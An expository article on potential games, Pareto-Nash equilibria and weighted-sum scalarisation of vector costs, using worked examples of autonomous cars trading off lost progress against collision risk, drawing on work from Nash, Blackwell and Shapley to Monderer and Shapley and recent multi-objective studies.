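# Potential games and Pareto-optimal pure equilibria for trading off safety costs among interacting AI agents

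## Cost tables, equilibria and two meanings of Pareto optimal

In a potential game, a single function tracks every player's incentive to change its action, so at least one stable outcome exists without anyone randomising. Engineers now apply this idea from game theory to machines that share a road or a racetrack. Each machine acts on its own costs and usually has several, such as lost time and the risk of a collision. When two cars each try to reduce both, one car's actions can increase the other's delay and collision risk. Can a designer adjust the cars' costs so that they settle on one predictable outcome, and will that outcome be good for them?

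In racing, for example, *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (2017) models two cars that each pick one trajectory from a finite set. It gives every pair of trajectories a payoff that reflects both progress and constraints such as avoiding collisions and staying on the track. *Vector Cost Bimatrix Games with Applications to Autonomous Racing* (Toaz and Bopardikar, 2025) studies a faster car trying to pass a slower one, but treats progress and safety as two separate costs.

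### One table, one equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a cost to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously. With two players, the costs fit in a grid where player 1 picks the row and player 2 picks the column. Suppose two cars approach a narrow stretch of road and each can be careful or fast. In each cell, the first number is player 1's cost and the second is player 2's cost.

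| | Player 2 careful | Player 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 careful** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 fast** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

A best reply is an action that minimizes a player's cost, given what the others do. If player 2 is careful, player 1's cost is 1 for being careful and 0 for being fast. If player 2 is fast, player 1's cost is 3 for being careful and 2 for being fast. Fast is the best reply either way. An action strictly dominates another if its cost is lower whatever the other players do, so fast strictly dominates careful here. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for player 2.

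A pure equilibrium is a combination of unrandomised actions in which no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own action. For two players with costs c₁ and c₂, the pair (a\*, b\*) is a pure equilibrium if c₁(a\*, b\*) ≤ c₁(a, b\*) for every row a, and c₂(a\*, b\*) ≤ c₂(a\*, b) for every column b. Fast/fast is a pure equilibrium because a player who slows down alone raises its cost from 2 to 3. It is the only one, because in every other cell a careful player can lower its cost by 1 by speeding up. Yet both players would be better off at careful/careful, where each has a cost of 1 instead of 2.

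This is the prisoner's dilemma with cars. In the usual story, told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept silent. The argument depends only on the order of the four costs, and each player needs to know only its own costs. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951), which gives the general theory of equilibrium points, includes a game with this structure as the second of six examples but does not single it out.

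A player who has no idea what the others will do may choose the action whose worst possible cost is smallest, called its security action or minimax action. Careful can cost 3 and fast at most 2, so the security action is fast. Two players who guard against the worst case therefore reach the same poor outcome as two who calculate best replies.

### Matching pennies

Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wants the coins to match and player 2 wants them to differ. The loser has a cost of 1 and the winner a cost of −1. At heads/heads, player 2 gains by switching to tails. Player 1 then gains by switching to tails, player 2 by switching back to heads, and player 1 by doing the same, which returns them to heads/heads. No potential game contains such a loop. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010)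 puts matching pennies in the same class as rock-paper-scissors and proves that games in this class have no pure equilibrium except in special cases. Heads and tails are both security actions, since each has a worst cost of 1, but no pair of them is stable.

Players can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. A mixed equilibrium is a combination of such strategies in which no player can lower its expected cost by changing only its own strategy. In the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability and has an expected cost of 0.

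Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. The proof defines a rule for adjusting any combination of mixed strategies. The rule adds to each action's probability the amount the player would save in expectation by switching to that action, counting a loss as zero, and then rescales each player's probabilities to sum to one. It is continuous and maps the set of all combinations into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some combination unchanged. In that combination, each player uses at least one action that costs no less than the player's average, so switching to it saves nothing. If any of the player's other actions offered a positive saving, rescaling would reduce the first action's probability. The probabilities don't change, so no player can gain by switching.

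A mixed equilibrium is a weak prediction for a vehicle designer because it gives only the odds of each outcome. It can also be fragile. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) examines a vehicle facing a family that may cross the road, where the vehicle's security strategy is to stop. If the vehicle plays its mixed equilibrium strategy, its expected payoff turns negative as soon as the family becomes more likely to cross than the equilibrium assumes, and stopping would have been better. Toaz and Bopardikar restrict their players to unrandomised actions.

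### Several costs per player

Each number in the careful/fast table combines components that a vector cost keeps separate. Suppose each car's cost is the pair (lost progress, collision risk). When both cars make the same choice, neither gains on the other and each loses 1 unit of progress. When one is careful and the other fast, the careful car gives way and loses 3 units, while the fast car loses none. Collision risk arises only when both are fast. Each cell below lists player 1's vector first.

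| | Player 2 careful | Player 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 careful** | (1, 0); (1, 0) | (3, 0); (0, 0) |
| **Player 1 fast** | (0, 0); (3, 0) | (1, 1); (1, 1) |

*Vector Cost Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2025) describes a game of this sort as several single-cost games played at once. In the progress game here, fast strictly dominates, so fast/fast is the only equilibrium, but in the collision-risk game fast/fast is the only outcome that is not an equilibrium.

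The usual way to combine a vector of costs into one number is a weighted sum, also called scalarisation. If A holds a player's progress costs and B its risk costs, the combined table is C = θ₁A + θ₂B, where the designer chooses the weights θ₁ and θ₂. With both weights at 1, summing the entries of each vector above gives the careful/fast table.

The choice of weights can change which outcomes are equilibria. If the weight on collision risk rises to 3, fast/fast costs each player 4 and the other cells stay the same. The best reply to a fast opponent is then careful, which costs 3. The bad equilibrium, fast/fast, disappears and is replaced by careful/fast and fast/careful, each of which favors a different player. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player is fast half the time, so both are fast in a quarter of encounters. The security action is now careful, since its worst cost is 3 against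 4 for fast, but careful/careful is still not an equilibrium because each player would rather speed up.

### Pareto optimal between players, and within one player

Writers on these games use "Pareto optimal" in two senses, and much depends on keeping them apart.

The older and more common sense compares outcomes across players. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Pareto Optimality*, consider an outside observer who does not rank one agent's interests above another's or know the units in which each agent measures outcomes. The observer can still say that one outcome is better than another if it is at least as good for every agent and strictly better for at least one. An outcome is *jointly Pareto optimal* when no other outcome is better in this sense. Fast/fast is not jointly Pareto optimal, since careful/careful is better for both players, but the other three cells are. Careful/fast qualifies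 even though player 1's cost is 3 and player 2's is 0, because every other cell gives player 2 a positive cost. Joint Pareto optimality excludes wasteful outcomes but does not measure how fairly costs are divided.

The other sense compares one player's actions on that player's own costs, with everyone else's actions held fixed. Toaz and Bopardikar use the term this way when they fix the opponent's action and compare the remaining player's choices on progress and safety. An action is *individually undominated* when no other action of the same player is at least as good on all the player's own costs and better on one. Lin, He and colleagues (2025) describe the limitation in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, writing that Pareto optimality of this kind "treats the other agents as part of a fixed environment". In their example of two traffic signals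 at neighbouring intersections, whether one controller can raise its throughput without being less fair to some queue depends on the other signal's plan.

In the table of vectors, fast/fast is Pareto optimal only in the individual sense, and careful/careful only in the joint sense. Against a fast opponent, a player gets (1, 1) for fast and (3, 0) for careful. Fast is better on progress and careful is better on risk, so fast is undominated for each player. But both players would be better off at careful/careful, with the same progress and no risk. Against a careful opponent, fast gives (0, 0) and careful gives (1, 0), so careful is dominated. The other two outcomes are Pareto optimal in both senses. A proof that a car's action is "Pareto optimal" in the individual sense is therefore no evidence that the cars have avoided a prisoner's dilemma.

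Ismaili (2015), in *Efficiency in Multi-objective Games*, analyzes a larger example, the tobacco market. Consumers care about money, addictive pleasure and length of life. When the industry sells and advertises, a smoker ends up 48,000 dollars poorer than a non-smoker over a lifetime and dies 20 years sooner, but is three steps higher on a four-step scale of pleasure. The added pleasure makes smoking individually undominated. The industry receives 36,000 dollars of the smoker's money, so each smoker leaves the group as a whole 12,000 dollars and 20 years of life worse off, and universal smoking is the worst outcome for both money and length of life. Ismaili leaves pleasure out of the joint comparison on the ground that addiction is irrational, an exclusion that the careful/fast example does not need. If pleasure were included, no other outcome would dominate universal smoking.

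Weighted sums bear only on the individual sense of Pareto optimality, and they don't always guarantee it. A player's best reply under positive weights is always individually undominated, because an action that was better on one cost and no worse on the other would have a lower sum. Toaz and Bopardikar object that weighting guarantees no optimality of any sort with respect to the original costs. That is too strong for best replies, but it holds for the weighted-sum players in their own model, who choose security actions. A security action guards against the worst column, and in the column the opponent picks, some other action may be better on both costs.

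Minimizing a weighted sum of costs can also miss an undominated option. *On Existence, Mixtures, Computation and Efficiency in Multi-objective Games* (Ismaili, 2018) gives an example in which, after conversion to costs, one player chooses among (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4). Here (3, 3) is undominated. With weight w on the first cost and 1 − w on the second, the three sums are 1 + 3w, 3 and 4 − 3w. The option (3, 3) has the lowest sum only if w is at least 2/3 and at most 1/3, which is impossible, so a designer who searches over weights will never find it.

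### Four separate properties

A designer who adjusts costs may want four things: that a pure equilibrium exists, that it is unique, that it is jointly Pareto optimal, and that agents acting on their costs reach it. The last three properties require the first, but otherwise none of the four implies any other.

Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, while some games have more than one. In the coordination game in Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *Game Theory Week 1*, two drivers do well if they choose the same side, left or right, and badly otherwise. Both matching outcomes are equilibria and jointly Pareto optimal, but drivers who cannot communicate may still pick different sides. In another of Nash's examples, restated in costs, both players have a cost of 0 in one cell and 1 in each of the other three. The zero-cost cell is an equilibrium, and so is the cell diagonally opposite, because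 a player who moves alone from there still has a cost of 1.

The careful/fast table has a unique equilibrium, fast/fast, which is worse for both agents than careful/careful. If we swap the two diagonal cells, careful/careful costs each agent 2 and fast/fast costs each agent 1. This game is known as Deadlock, and Shor lists it as the simplest of William Poundstone's social dilemmas. Fast still strictly dominates and fast/fast is still the only equilibrium, but it is now jointly Pareto optimal. Candogan and colleagues show that one can change the quality of an equilibrium without moving it.

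Players may never reach a pure equilibrium even if it is unique and jointly Pareto optimal. Suppose matching pennies has a third action, walking away, which gives both players a cost of 0 if they both choose it and a cost of 2 if only one does. Both walking away is then the only pure equilibrium, and no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. But players who start with heads or tails and take turns making best replies will never get there. When one player shows heads or tails, the other can get a cost of −1 by showing the winning side or a cost of 2 by walking away, so they keep cycling through heads and tails forever.

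People do not always settle on the equilibrium either. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row, and the players did not keep to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash replied in writing that 100 linked rounds are a different game from a single round, and that people cannot be expected to reason backwards through so many moves.

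## From 1956: players with several costs at once

In 1956, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lloyd Shapley extended game theory to players who have several costs and do not combine them into one number. Blackwell studied what such a player can guarantee against any opponent, while Shapley studied which outcomes are stable when every player has several costs.

### What one player can guarantee

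With a single cost, a player who may randomise can keep its expected cost at or below a certain level, whatever the opponent does. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the player could not guarantee less even if it knew the opponent's randomised strategy in advance. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, looked for a counterpart for vectors. The player picks a target set, such as "lost progress at most 1/4 and collision risk at most 1/4", because a vector has no single level to stay below.

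Suppose a car reaches a crossing where another vehicle may pull out. The table lists the car's costs as (lost progress, collision risk).

| | Other stays | Other pulls out |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| **Give way** | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

If the car gives way with probability x, it expects to lose x units of progress when the other vehicle stays, and its expected risk is 1 − x when the other vehicle pulls out. One of these is always at least 1/2, so in a single encounter the car cannot guarantee less than 1/2 on both costs. But if the car knew that the other vehicle pulls out with probability y, it could give way with the same probability, and both expected costs would be y(1 − y), which never exceeds 1/4. For a player with only one cost, such knowledge does not lower the cost it can guarantee. For two or more costs, *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*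 (2026) restates the point that simple counterexamples rule out reaching the target in a single step.

Blackwell proved that playing many rounds can make up for not knowing the opponent's strategy. His result applies to any target set that includes its boundary and every straight line between two of its points. If the player could hit the target in one round whenever it knew the opponent's strategy, then over many rounds it can bring its average cost vector as close to the target as it likes without that knowledge. Otherwise, no strategy guarantees this. The car can therefore hold both averages to about 1/4 in the long run, even against a driver who tries to prevent it.

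The strategy uses weighted sums, but the weights change from round to round. After each encounter, the car calculates how far each average lies above its target and uses these two excesses as weights. It then chooses its action at random, with probabilities that minimize the worst expected value of the weighted sum. In this game, it gives way with a probability equal to the risk excess divided by the sum of both excesses. The car therefore gives way more often as its excess risk grows relative to its excess lost time.

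Blackwell also noticed that his theorem yields a no-regret algorithm, whose long-run average cost is no higher than that of the best fixed action in hindsight. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, proved that any algorithm for approachability can be efficiently converted into one for no-regret learning, and vice versa.

### Shapley's equilibrium points

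Blackwell's guarantee covers one player against the worst opponent and does not predict where two such players will settle. *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs* (Shapley and Rigby, 1959) traces Shapley's question to Fred Rigby's military operations research group, which had to analyze a battle in which one side moved forces and the other tried to stop them. Each pair of strategies produced both a delay and losses to the moving force. Some exchange rate between the two had to exist, since both would matter in the next battle, but the group could not estimate it. So it solved the game under several arbitrary weightings, which Rigby found unsatisfactory.

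Shapley's *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs* (1956), written for the RAND Corporation, introduced the theory of games in which each player has several costs. The players do not assign weights to these costs. At a "strong" equilibrium point, no player can lower one of its costs by changing only its own strategy without raising another. Later writers call this a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. Shapley's "weak" version rules out only changes that lower all of a player's costs at once.

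In the careful/fast game, careful is dominated only when the opponent also plays careful, and three of the four outcomes are Pareto-Nash equilibria. The exception is careful/careful, the only outcome that both players prefer to fast/fast.

Shapley proved that the strong equilibrium points are exactly the ordinary equilibria of weighted games in which each player has its own weights, all positive. For the weak equilibrium points, some of a player's weights may be zero, but not all. In the careful/fast game, a player facing a fast opponent prefers to be careful if its weight on risk is more than twice its weight on progress. If only player 1 has such weights, the only equilibrium is careful/fast. If neither player does, the only equilibrium is fast/fast.

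An equilibrium of the weighted game is always Pareto-Nash, since best replies under positive weights are individually undominated. The converse depends on players being able to randomise. With two costs and the opponent's strategy fixed, the expected costs of all the player's strategies, including mixed ones, fill a polygon whose corners correspond to unrandomised actions. An undominated point lies on the polygon's lower-left edge, where some straight line touches the polygon without cutting it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

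Shapley noted that the same reasoning applies to games that are not zero-sum, but he found the case for noncooperative solutions less compelling in those games. A later paper, *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations*, develops the general case and relates it to a model in which each player is an organization whose factions bargain.

### Too many equilibria

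With two costs, the set of equilibria has two free parameters, one for each player's relative weighting of the costs. With K + 1 costs, it typically has 2K. Shapley and Rigby thought this should disappoint nobody, since the modeler had left out the exchange rates between costs that would fix these parameters. They added that the set may still cover only a small part of all strategy pairs, which narrows the range of weights worth arguing about.

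Ismaili's results are less encouraging for prediction, because they show that a game can have many equilibria. Ismaili (2018) considers random games with n players and α actions each, in which every player has β undominated replies to any choice of actions by the others. A given outcome is undominated for one player with probability β/α, and for all of them with probability (β/α)ⁿ. There are αⁿ outcomes, so the expected number of pure Pareto-Nash equilibria is βⁿ. When every player has a single best reply, there is one equilibrium on average. With five players and two undominated replies each, the expected number is 32, and the actual number lies between 16 and 48 with probability at least 7/8. In Ismaili's 2015 paper, the typical number of equilibria with two costs grows like the square root of the number of outcomes, and each further cost raises the share of outcomes that are equilibria.

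These equilibria can also be inefficient. In Ismaili's worked example, five shops each choose between two activities and care about revenue and the natural resources left for their children. Of the 32 outcomes, 13 are Pareto-Nash equilibria. He adds up each objective over all shops and compares the worst equilibria with efficient outcomes. The equilibria guarantee at most 65% of the efficient revenue, and only 50% if the guarantee for resources must be 100%. The payoffs are random integers, so these percentages don't estimate losses for real shops. In his tobacco model, the worst equilibrium keeps 75% of the money and 73% of the years of life.

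A Pareto-Nash equilibrium still rules out dominated actions, but a designer who knows only that two cars will reach one may know little about how they will behave.

### An option that no weights select

Weighted sums can miss an undominated option, like (3, 3) in Ismaili's example. They also miss (2.5, 2.5) if the other car's action is fixed and a car can choose among costs of (0, 4), (2.5, 2.5) and (4, 0), with lost progress again listed first. When the weights sum to one, the middle option always has a weighted cost of 2.5, while the better of the other two has a weighted cost of 2 or less.

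This does not contradict Shapley's theorem, because his players may randomise. Tossing a coin between the extremes gives expected costs of (2, 2), which beats the middle option on both costs, so the middle option is not an equilibrium choice in his sense. If the players cannot randomise, as in the 2025 algorithm that adjusts one agent's costs, the coin toss is unavailable and the converse half of the theorem fails.

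Ismaili calls it a severe inconsistency that a pure Pareto-Nash equilibrium can stop being an equilibrium once players may randomise. He proposes counting every mixture of undominated actions as an equilibrium strategy, which restores the middle option but makes the set of equilibria even larger. Lin and colleagues take the opposite view and consider it a flaw if a choice rule picks a balanced option when some mixture has better expected results on every objective.

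The right view depends on what the costs mean. If a car makes the same pass thousands of times and only total delay and total collisions matter, the coin toss is better. If a regulator limits the risk of each manoeuvre to 3, the coin toss breaks that limit half the time.

### Valuing the average or averaging the values

No weighted sum of costs can express a cap on risk. A car that minimizes lost progress while keeping risk at 3 or below chooses (2.5, 2.5), and so does a car that minimizes the larger of its two costs. According to Ismaili, earlier work recovers every Pareto-Nash equilibrium with a weighted-maximum rule of this kind, but the rule has too many parameters for practical computation.

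A player with nonlinear preferences who randomizes must decide whether to apply them before or after averaging the outcomes. For example, the car that minimizes its larger cost could toss the coin between (0, 4) and (4, 0). Each outcome has a larger cost of 4, so if the car applies its preferences before averaging, the coin has a value of 4 and the car prefers the middle option at 2.5. If it averages the outcomes first, it gets (2, 2), which has a value of 2, and it prefers the coin.

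In *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) recommend computing the utility of each outcome and then averaging when a single play matters to the user. When the game repeats and only the long-run average counts, they recommend averaging the payoffs first and then computing the utility of that average. They prove that the two criteria agree when utility is a weighted sum of the objectives. When utility is nonlinear, the choice of criterion can change which equilibria exist, or whether there are any.

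If players value each outcome's cost vector and then average those values, the designer can apply each player's preference to every cell of the cost table and get an ordinary game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. An equilibrium may not exist if players average the cost vectors first and then value the result. Suppose each of two cars is either careful, which adds one unit of delay for both, or fast, which adds one unit of risk for both. Both cars always bear the same cost vector (delay, risk).

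| | Player 2 careful | Player 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 careful** | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| **Player 1 fast** | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

Player 1 minimizes the product of its two average costs, and player 2 minimizes the sum of their squares. The product is lowest when the costs are unequal, and the sum of squares is lowest when they are equal. Player 1 therefore wants to match player 2's action, and player 2 wants to differ, as in matching pennies.

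Unlike matching pennies, where both players can settle on equal odds, this game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. If player 2 is fast half the time, player 1 gets average costs of (1.5, 0.5) by always being careful, with a product of 0.75. Randomising equally would give (1, 1), with a product of 1. Whatever player 2 does, player 1's best reply is a single action. Player 2's best reply to either action is the other one, and player 1 then wants to switch. If both players averaged values instead of costs, equal odds would be an equilibrium.

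Player 1's preference for extremes causes the problem. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) proves that an equilibrium exists if every player's preferences are continuous and no mixture of two cost vectors is worse than the worse of the two. Player 2 meets this condition, but player 1 does not. The paper also shows that strictly convex utility functions, which favor extremes, do not guarantee an equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* (Röpke, 2023) describes a way to translate such games into ordinary games with infinitely many actions. This makes the lack of an equilibrium less surprising, because Nash's theorem covers only finite games.

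Pure equilibria are easier to handle. Röpke and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium among players who evaluate their average cost vector is also one among players who evaluate each outcome's cost vector and then average the results. The converse holds if no player ever rates a mixture of two cost vectors above both of them. For such players, a designer can convert the vectors to single numbers and then search the resulting table for pure equilibria. The car that minimizes its larger cost does not meet this condition, because its best single action costs (2.5, 2.5) and the larger of its two average costs is lower with the coin toss.

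Nonlinear preferences can also make every equilibrium inefficient. Mannion and Rădulescu (2023), in *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, study a game with two actions each in which both players always receive the same payoff vector but value it differently. They check 10,201 joint strategies under 10,201 combinations of preferences. With weighted sums, at least one equilibrium was always Pareto optimal, meaning that no other joint strategy did better on one objective and no worse on the other. With weighted products, some combinations of preferences had only equilibria that were not Pareto optimal. The search covers only a grid in one small game, but one such case is enough to show that this can happen.

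### Games that unfold over time

Cars that race or merge make many decisions, and each one changes the situation they face next. A Markov game models this by letting the players' joint action affect their current costs and the next state. Lin and colleagues give each player a vector of costs at every step and apply the Pareto-Nash condition to the expected total of each cost.

They prove that every finite game of this kind has a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. They give each player's costs any positive weights and work backwards from the last step. This leaves an ordinary finite game at each state, which has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. Together, these equilibria form an equilibrium of the whole weighted game. Because the weights are positive, Shapley's argument shows that it is also a Pareto-Nash equilibrium of the original game.

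Their second theorem extends his converse by showing that every Pareto-Nash equilibrium is an equilibrium of some game with positive weights. The proof is difficult because early choices change which states come later, so a player's total cost is not a linear function of its policy. Lin and colleagues therefore describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of step, state and action. Total costs are linear in these frequencies, so the achievable cost vectors again form a shape with flat sides and corners.

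Both theorems assume finitely many players, states, actions and steps, a fixed starting state, and players who randomise independently according to the current state and step. Finiteness matters for the converse because, as Shapley had already warned, positive weights may not exist if the set of achievable costs is round. For example, if a car with a continuous choice of steering angles could achieve every combination of lost progress and risk in a disc, the point with the least lost progress would be undominated, but only a weight of zero on risk would select it.

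Learning the equilibrium from experience gives a weaker guarantee. An approximate equilibrium of a weighted game is only guaranteed to be an approximate weak equilibrium, in which no player can improve all its costs at once by more than a small amount. For example, a player choosing between costs of (1, 0) and (0, 0) can pick (1, 0) and still meet this condition, because switching would lower only its first cost.

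Lin and colleagues also give an algorithm that explores before the weights are set, then computes an equilibrium for whatever weights are chosen later. In four simulated two-agent environments, it came closer to equilibrium than the methods they compared it with. It reached the hard-to-find states in 30 to 48% of training episodes, compared with less than 0.05% for methods without directed exploration. Its advantage disappeared when those states were easy to reach. The data it needs grows with the number of joint actions, which can grow exponentially with the number of players.

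The existence theorem does not guarantee a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which no player randomises. For example, matching pennies with the same cost counted twice is a Markov game with one state and one step, and it has no pure Pareto-Nash equilibrium. Ismaili proves that a finite game has one if a single vector-valued function tracks every player's change in each cost.

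## 1973 to 1996: one function behind every player's incentives

For players with a single cost, the idea of one function that tracks everyone's incentives goes back to 1973, when Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games. In these games, players choose from shared facilities, such as roads, and the cost of using a facility depends only on how many players use it. Rosenthal showed that every finite congestion game has a pure equilibrium.

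Suppose three cars choose between a narrow road and a bypass. The narrow road costs each user 2 if one car takes it, 4 if two do and 6 if all three do. The bypass always costs 7. If the cars are added one at a time, Rosenthal's function is the sum of the cost each car faces when it joins its road. With two cars on the narrow road and one on the bypass, it equals 2 + 4 + 7 = 13.

| Cars on the narrow road | Rosenthal's function | Total cost |
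|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 21 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 |

If the last car on the bypass moves to the narrow road, its cost falls from 7 to 6 and the function falls by the same amount, from 13 to 12. The order of arrival does not affect the sum, so any car that switches can count as the last to arrive. Its change in cost therefore always equals the change in the function.

The function is lowest when all three cars take the narrow road, and no car can then lower its own cost by leaving. But the total cost is lowest with only two cars there. The third car saves 1 by joining them but adds 2 to the cost of each of the other two, and the function doesn't count that added cost.

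### The exact potential

In *Potential Games* (1996), Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley turned this property into a definition. Write cᵢ for player i's cost and a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone else. A function P of all players' actions is an exact potential if

cᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − cᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − P(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

for every player i, every two of its actions aᵢ and bᵢ, and every a₋ᵢ. Any two outcomes are linked by a series of moves by single players, and the formula fixes the change in P at each move, so P is unique up to an added constant.

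Two looser kinds of potential are also common. With a weighted potential, a move by player i changes that player's cost by wᵢ times the change in P, where wᵢ is a positive number that may differ between players. With an ordinal potential, a player's move lowers that player's cost exactly when it lowers P.

In a finite game, P has a minimum. If some player could lower its cost by moving away from the minimum, the move would also lower P, which is impossible. The minimum is therefore a pure equilibrium.

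Players can also find an equilibrium without knowing P. Monderer and Shapley defined an improvement path as a sequence of moves in which players move one at a time and each move lowers the mover's cost. Every step lowers P, so the path never returns to an earlier outcome. In a game with m outcomes, it therefore ends after at most m − 1 steps, at an outcome where no player can lower their cost by moving alone. That outcome is a pure equilibrium. Both arguments depend only on the direction of each change, so they also hold for weighted and ordinal potentials.

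Conversely, if every improvement path in a finite game ends, the game has a generalised ordinal potential. This is a function that must fall whenever the mover's cost falls but may also change when that cost stays the same. The length of the longest improvement path starting at each outcome is such a function, because each improvement lowers it by at least one.

An improvement path may stop before it reaches the potential's minimum. In Nash's example with one zero-cost cell, the shared cost is its own potential, but players who start at the equilibrium diagonally opposite that cell stay there. Players are guaranteed to settle only if they take turns. If two drivers on mismatched sides of the road both switch at once, they are still mismatched and can keep switching forever.

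### The four-cycle test

Monderer and Shapley used loops of four moves to check whether a cost table has an exact potential P. In each loop, player 1 changes its row, player 2 changes its column, player 1 returns to the first row and player 2 returns to the first column. If P exists, each move changes the mover's cost by the same amount as P, so the four changes must add up to zero because P returns to its starting value. Monderer and Shapley proved that a two-player game has an exact potential if and only if the changes add up to zero for every pair of rows and every pair of columns.

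The test needs only the difference between the two players' tables, as Liu and Zhu (2015), in *On Potential Equations of Finite Games*, restate it. If rᵢⱼ is player 2's cost minus player 1's in row i and column j, the condition is

rᵢⱼ − rᵢ′ⱼ − rᵢⱼ′ + rᵢ′ⱼ′ = 0.

In matching pennies, r is 2 where the coins match and −2 where they differ. The sum is 8, so the game has no exact potential.

A table with ten rows and ten columns contains 2,025 such loops. Liu and Zhu cite an earlier result by Hino that it is enough to check the 81 loops between neighbouring rows and columns. They also get 81 equations by comparing every cell with the last row and last column, and they prove that no smaller set of equations is enough. With more than two players, a game has an exact potential if and only if every two-player game formed by fixing the other players' actions has one.

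When the test succeeds, Liu and Zhu's formula gives the potential by adding the last row of r to every row of player 1's table. Every entry in a column changes by the same amount, so player 1's incentives stay the same, and the four-cycle condition ensures that the potential also matches player 2's incentives.

### A potential with a bad minimum

In the careful/fast table, r is 0 when both cars are careful, −3 when only player 2 is fast, 3 when only player 1 is fast and 0 when both are fast. The four-cycle sum is 0 − 3 + 3 + 0 = 0, so the game has an exact potential. Adding the last row of r, which is (3, 0), to player 1's table gives 4, 3, 3 and 2. Subtracting 2 from every entry gives:

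| | Player 2 careful | Player 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 careful** | 2 | 1 |
| **Player 1 fast** | 1 | 0 |

Speeding up always lowers both the driver's cost and the potential by 1. Every improvement path reaches fast/fast in at most two steps. This is the game's only equilibrium, but it is jointly bad for the drivers.

The total cost in the four cells is 2, 3, 3 and 4, so the potential is 4 minus the total cost. By minimizing the potential, the players maximize their total cost. This happens because driving fast lowers a car's own cost by 1 and raises the other car's cost by 2, and the potential includes only the first change. A potential guarantees that a pure equilibrium exists and that selfish improvements eventually end, but it does not guarantee a good outcome.

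### Every exact potential game is a congestion game

Monderer and Shapley also proved that a finite game has an exact potential if and only if it can be written as a congestion game. Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues later gave an easier proof in *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered*.

Each player's cost cᵢ is the sum of the potential P and a remainder, Dᵢ = cᵢ − P. When player i changes its action, cᵢ and P change equally, so Dᵢ depends only on what the others do and never affects player i's choice. *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* (Facchini, van Megen and colleagues, 1997) shows that a game is a potential game exactly when it can be split this way, into a coordination game, in which all players have the same cost, and a "dummy" game, in which no player can affect its own cost.

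One set of facilities, with one facility for each outcome, then reproduces P. A player uses a facility if the player's action is part of that outcome. Each user incurs a cost equal to the value of P at that outcome, but only when all players use the facility. This happens only for the outcome they chose, so each player incurs P once.

Another set of facilities adds the remainders. This set has one facility for each player i and each combination of the others' actions. Player i always uses that facility, and any other player uses it only when their action differs from their action in the combination. The facility charges Dᵢ to a lone user and nothing otherwise. Player i is alone there exactly when the others choose that combination, so the facility charges player i the right remainder.

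These facilities need not resemble roads, and some of their charges may be negative, but the equivalence requires all users of a facility to face the same charge. *Representation of finite games as network congestion games* proves that networks can represent every finite game if players can have different cost functions for the same link. One such game is matching pennies, which has neither a potential nor a pure equilibrium, so neither is guaranteed without a common charge.

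### Several costs and the same weights

Suppose each player has several costs, and cost k has an exact potential Pₖ. If every player multiplies cost k by the same weight θₖ and adds up the results, then θ₁P₁ + θ₂P₂ + … is an exact potential for the weighted game. This is because when one player moves, each of its costs changes by the same amount as that cost's potential, so the weighted sums of the costs and the potentials also change by the same amount.

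In the careful/fast game, lost progress and collision risk each have a potential:

| | Progress potential | Risk potential | Sum, risk weight 1 | Sum, risk weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both careful** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Only player 1 fast** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Only player 2 fast** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Both fast** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With a weight of 1 on risk, the sum equals the potential already calculated plus 1. With a weight of 3, the sum is lowest in the two cells where exactly one car is fast. These are the two pure equilibria that appeared when the designer raised the weight on risk.

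### Different weights

If player 1 gives risk a weight of 1 and player 2 gives it a weight of 3, the four-cycle sum becomes 2, so the game no longer has an exact potential. It still has an ordinal potential, which equals 3 when both are careful, 2 when only player 2 is fast, 1 when both are fast and 0 when only player 1 is fast. Improvement paths still end, always with player 1 fast and player 2 careful.

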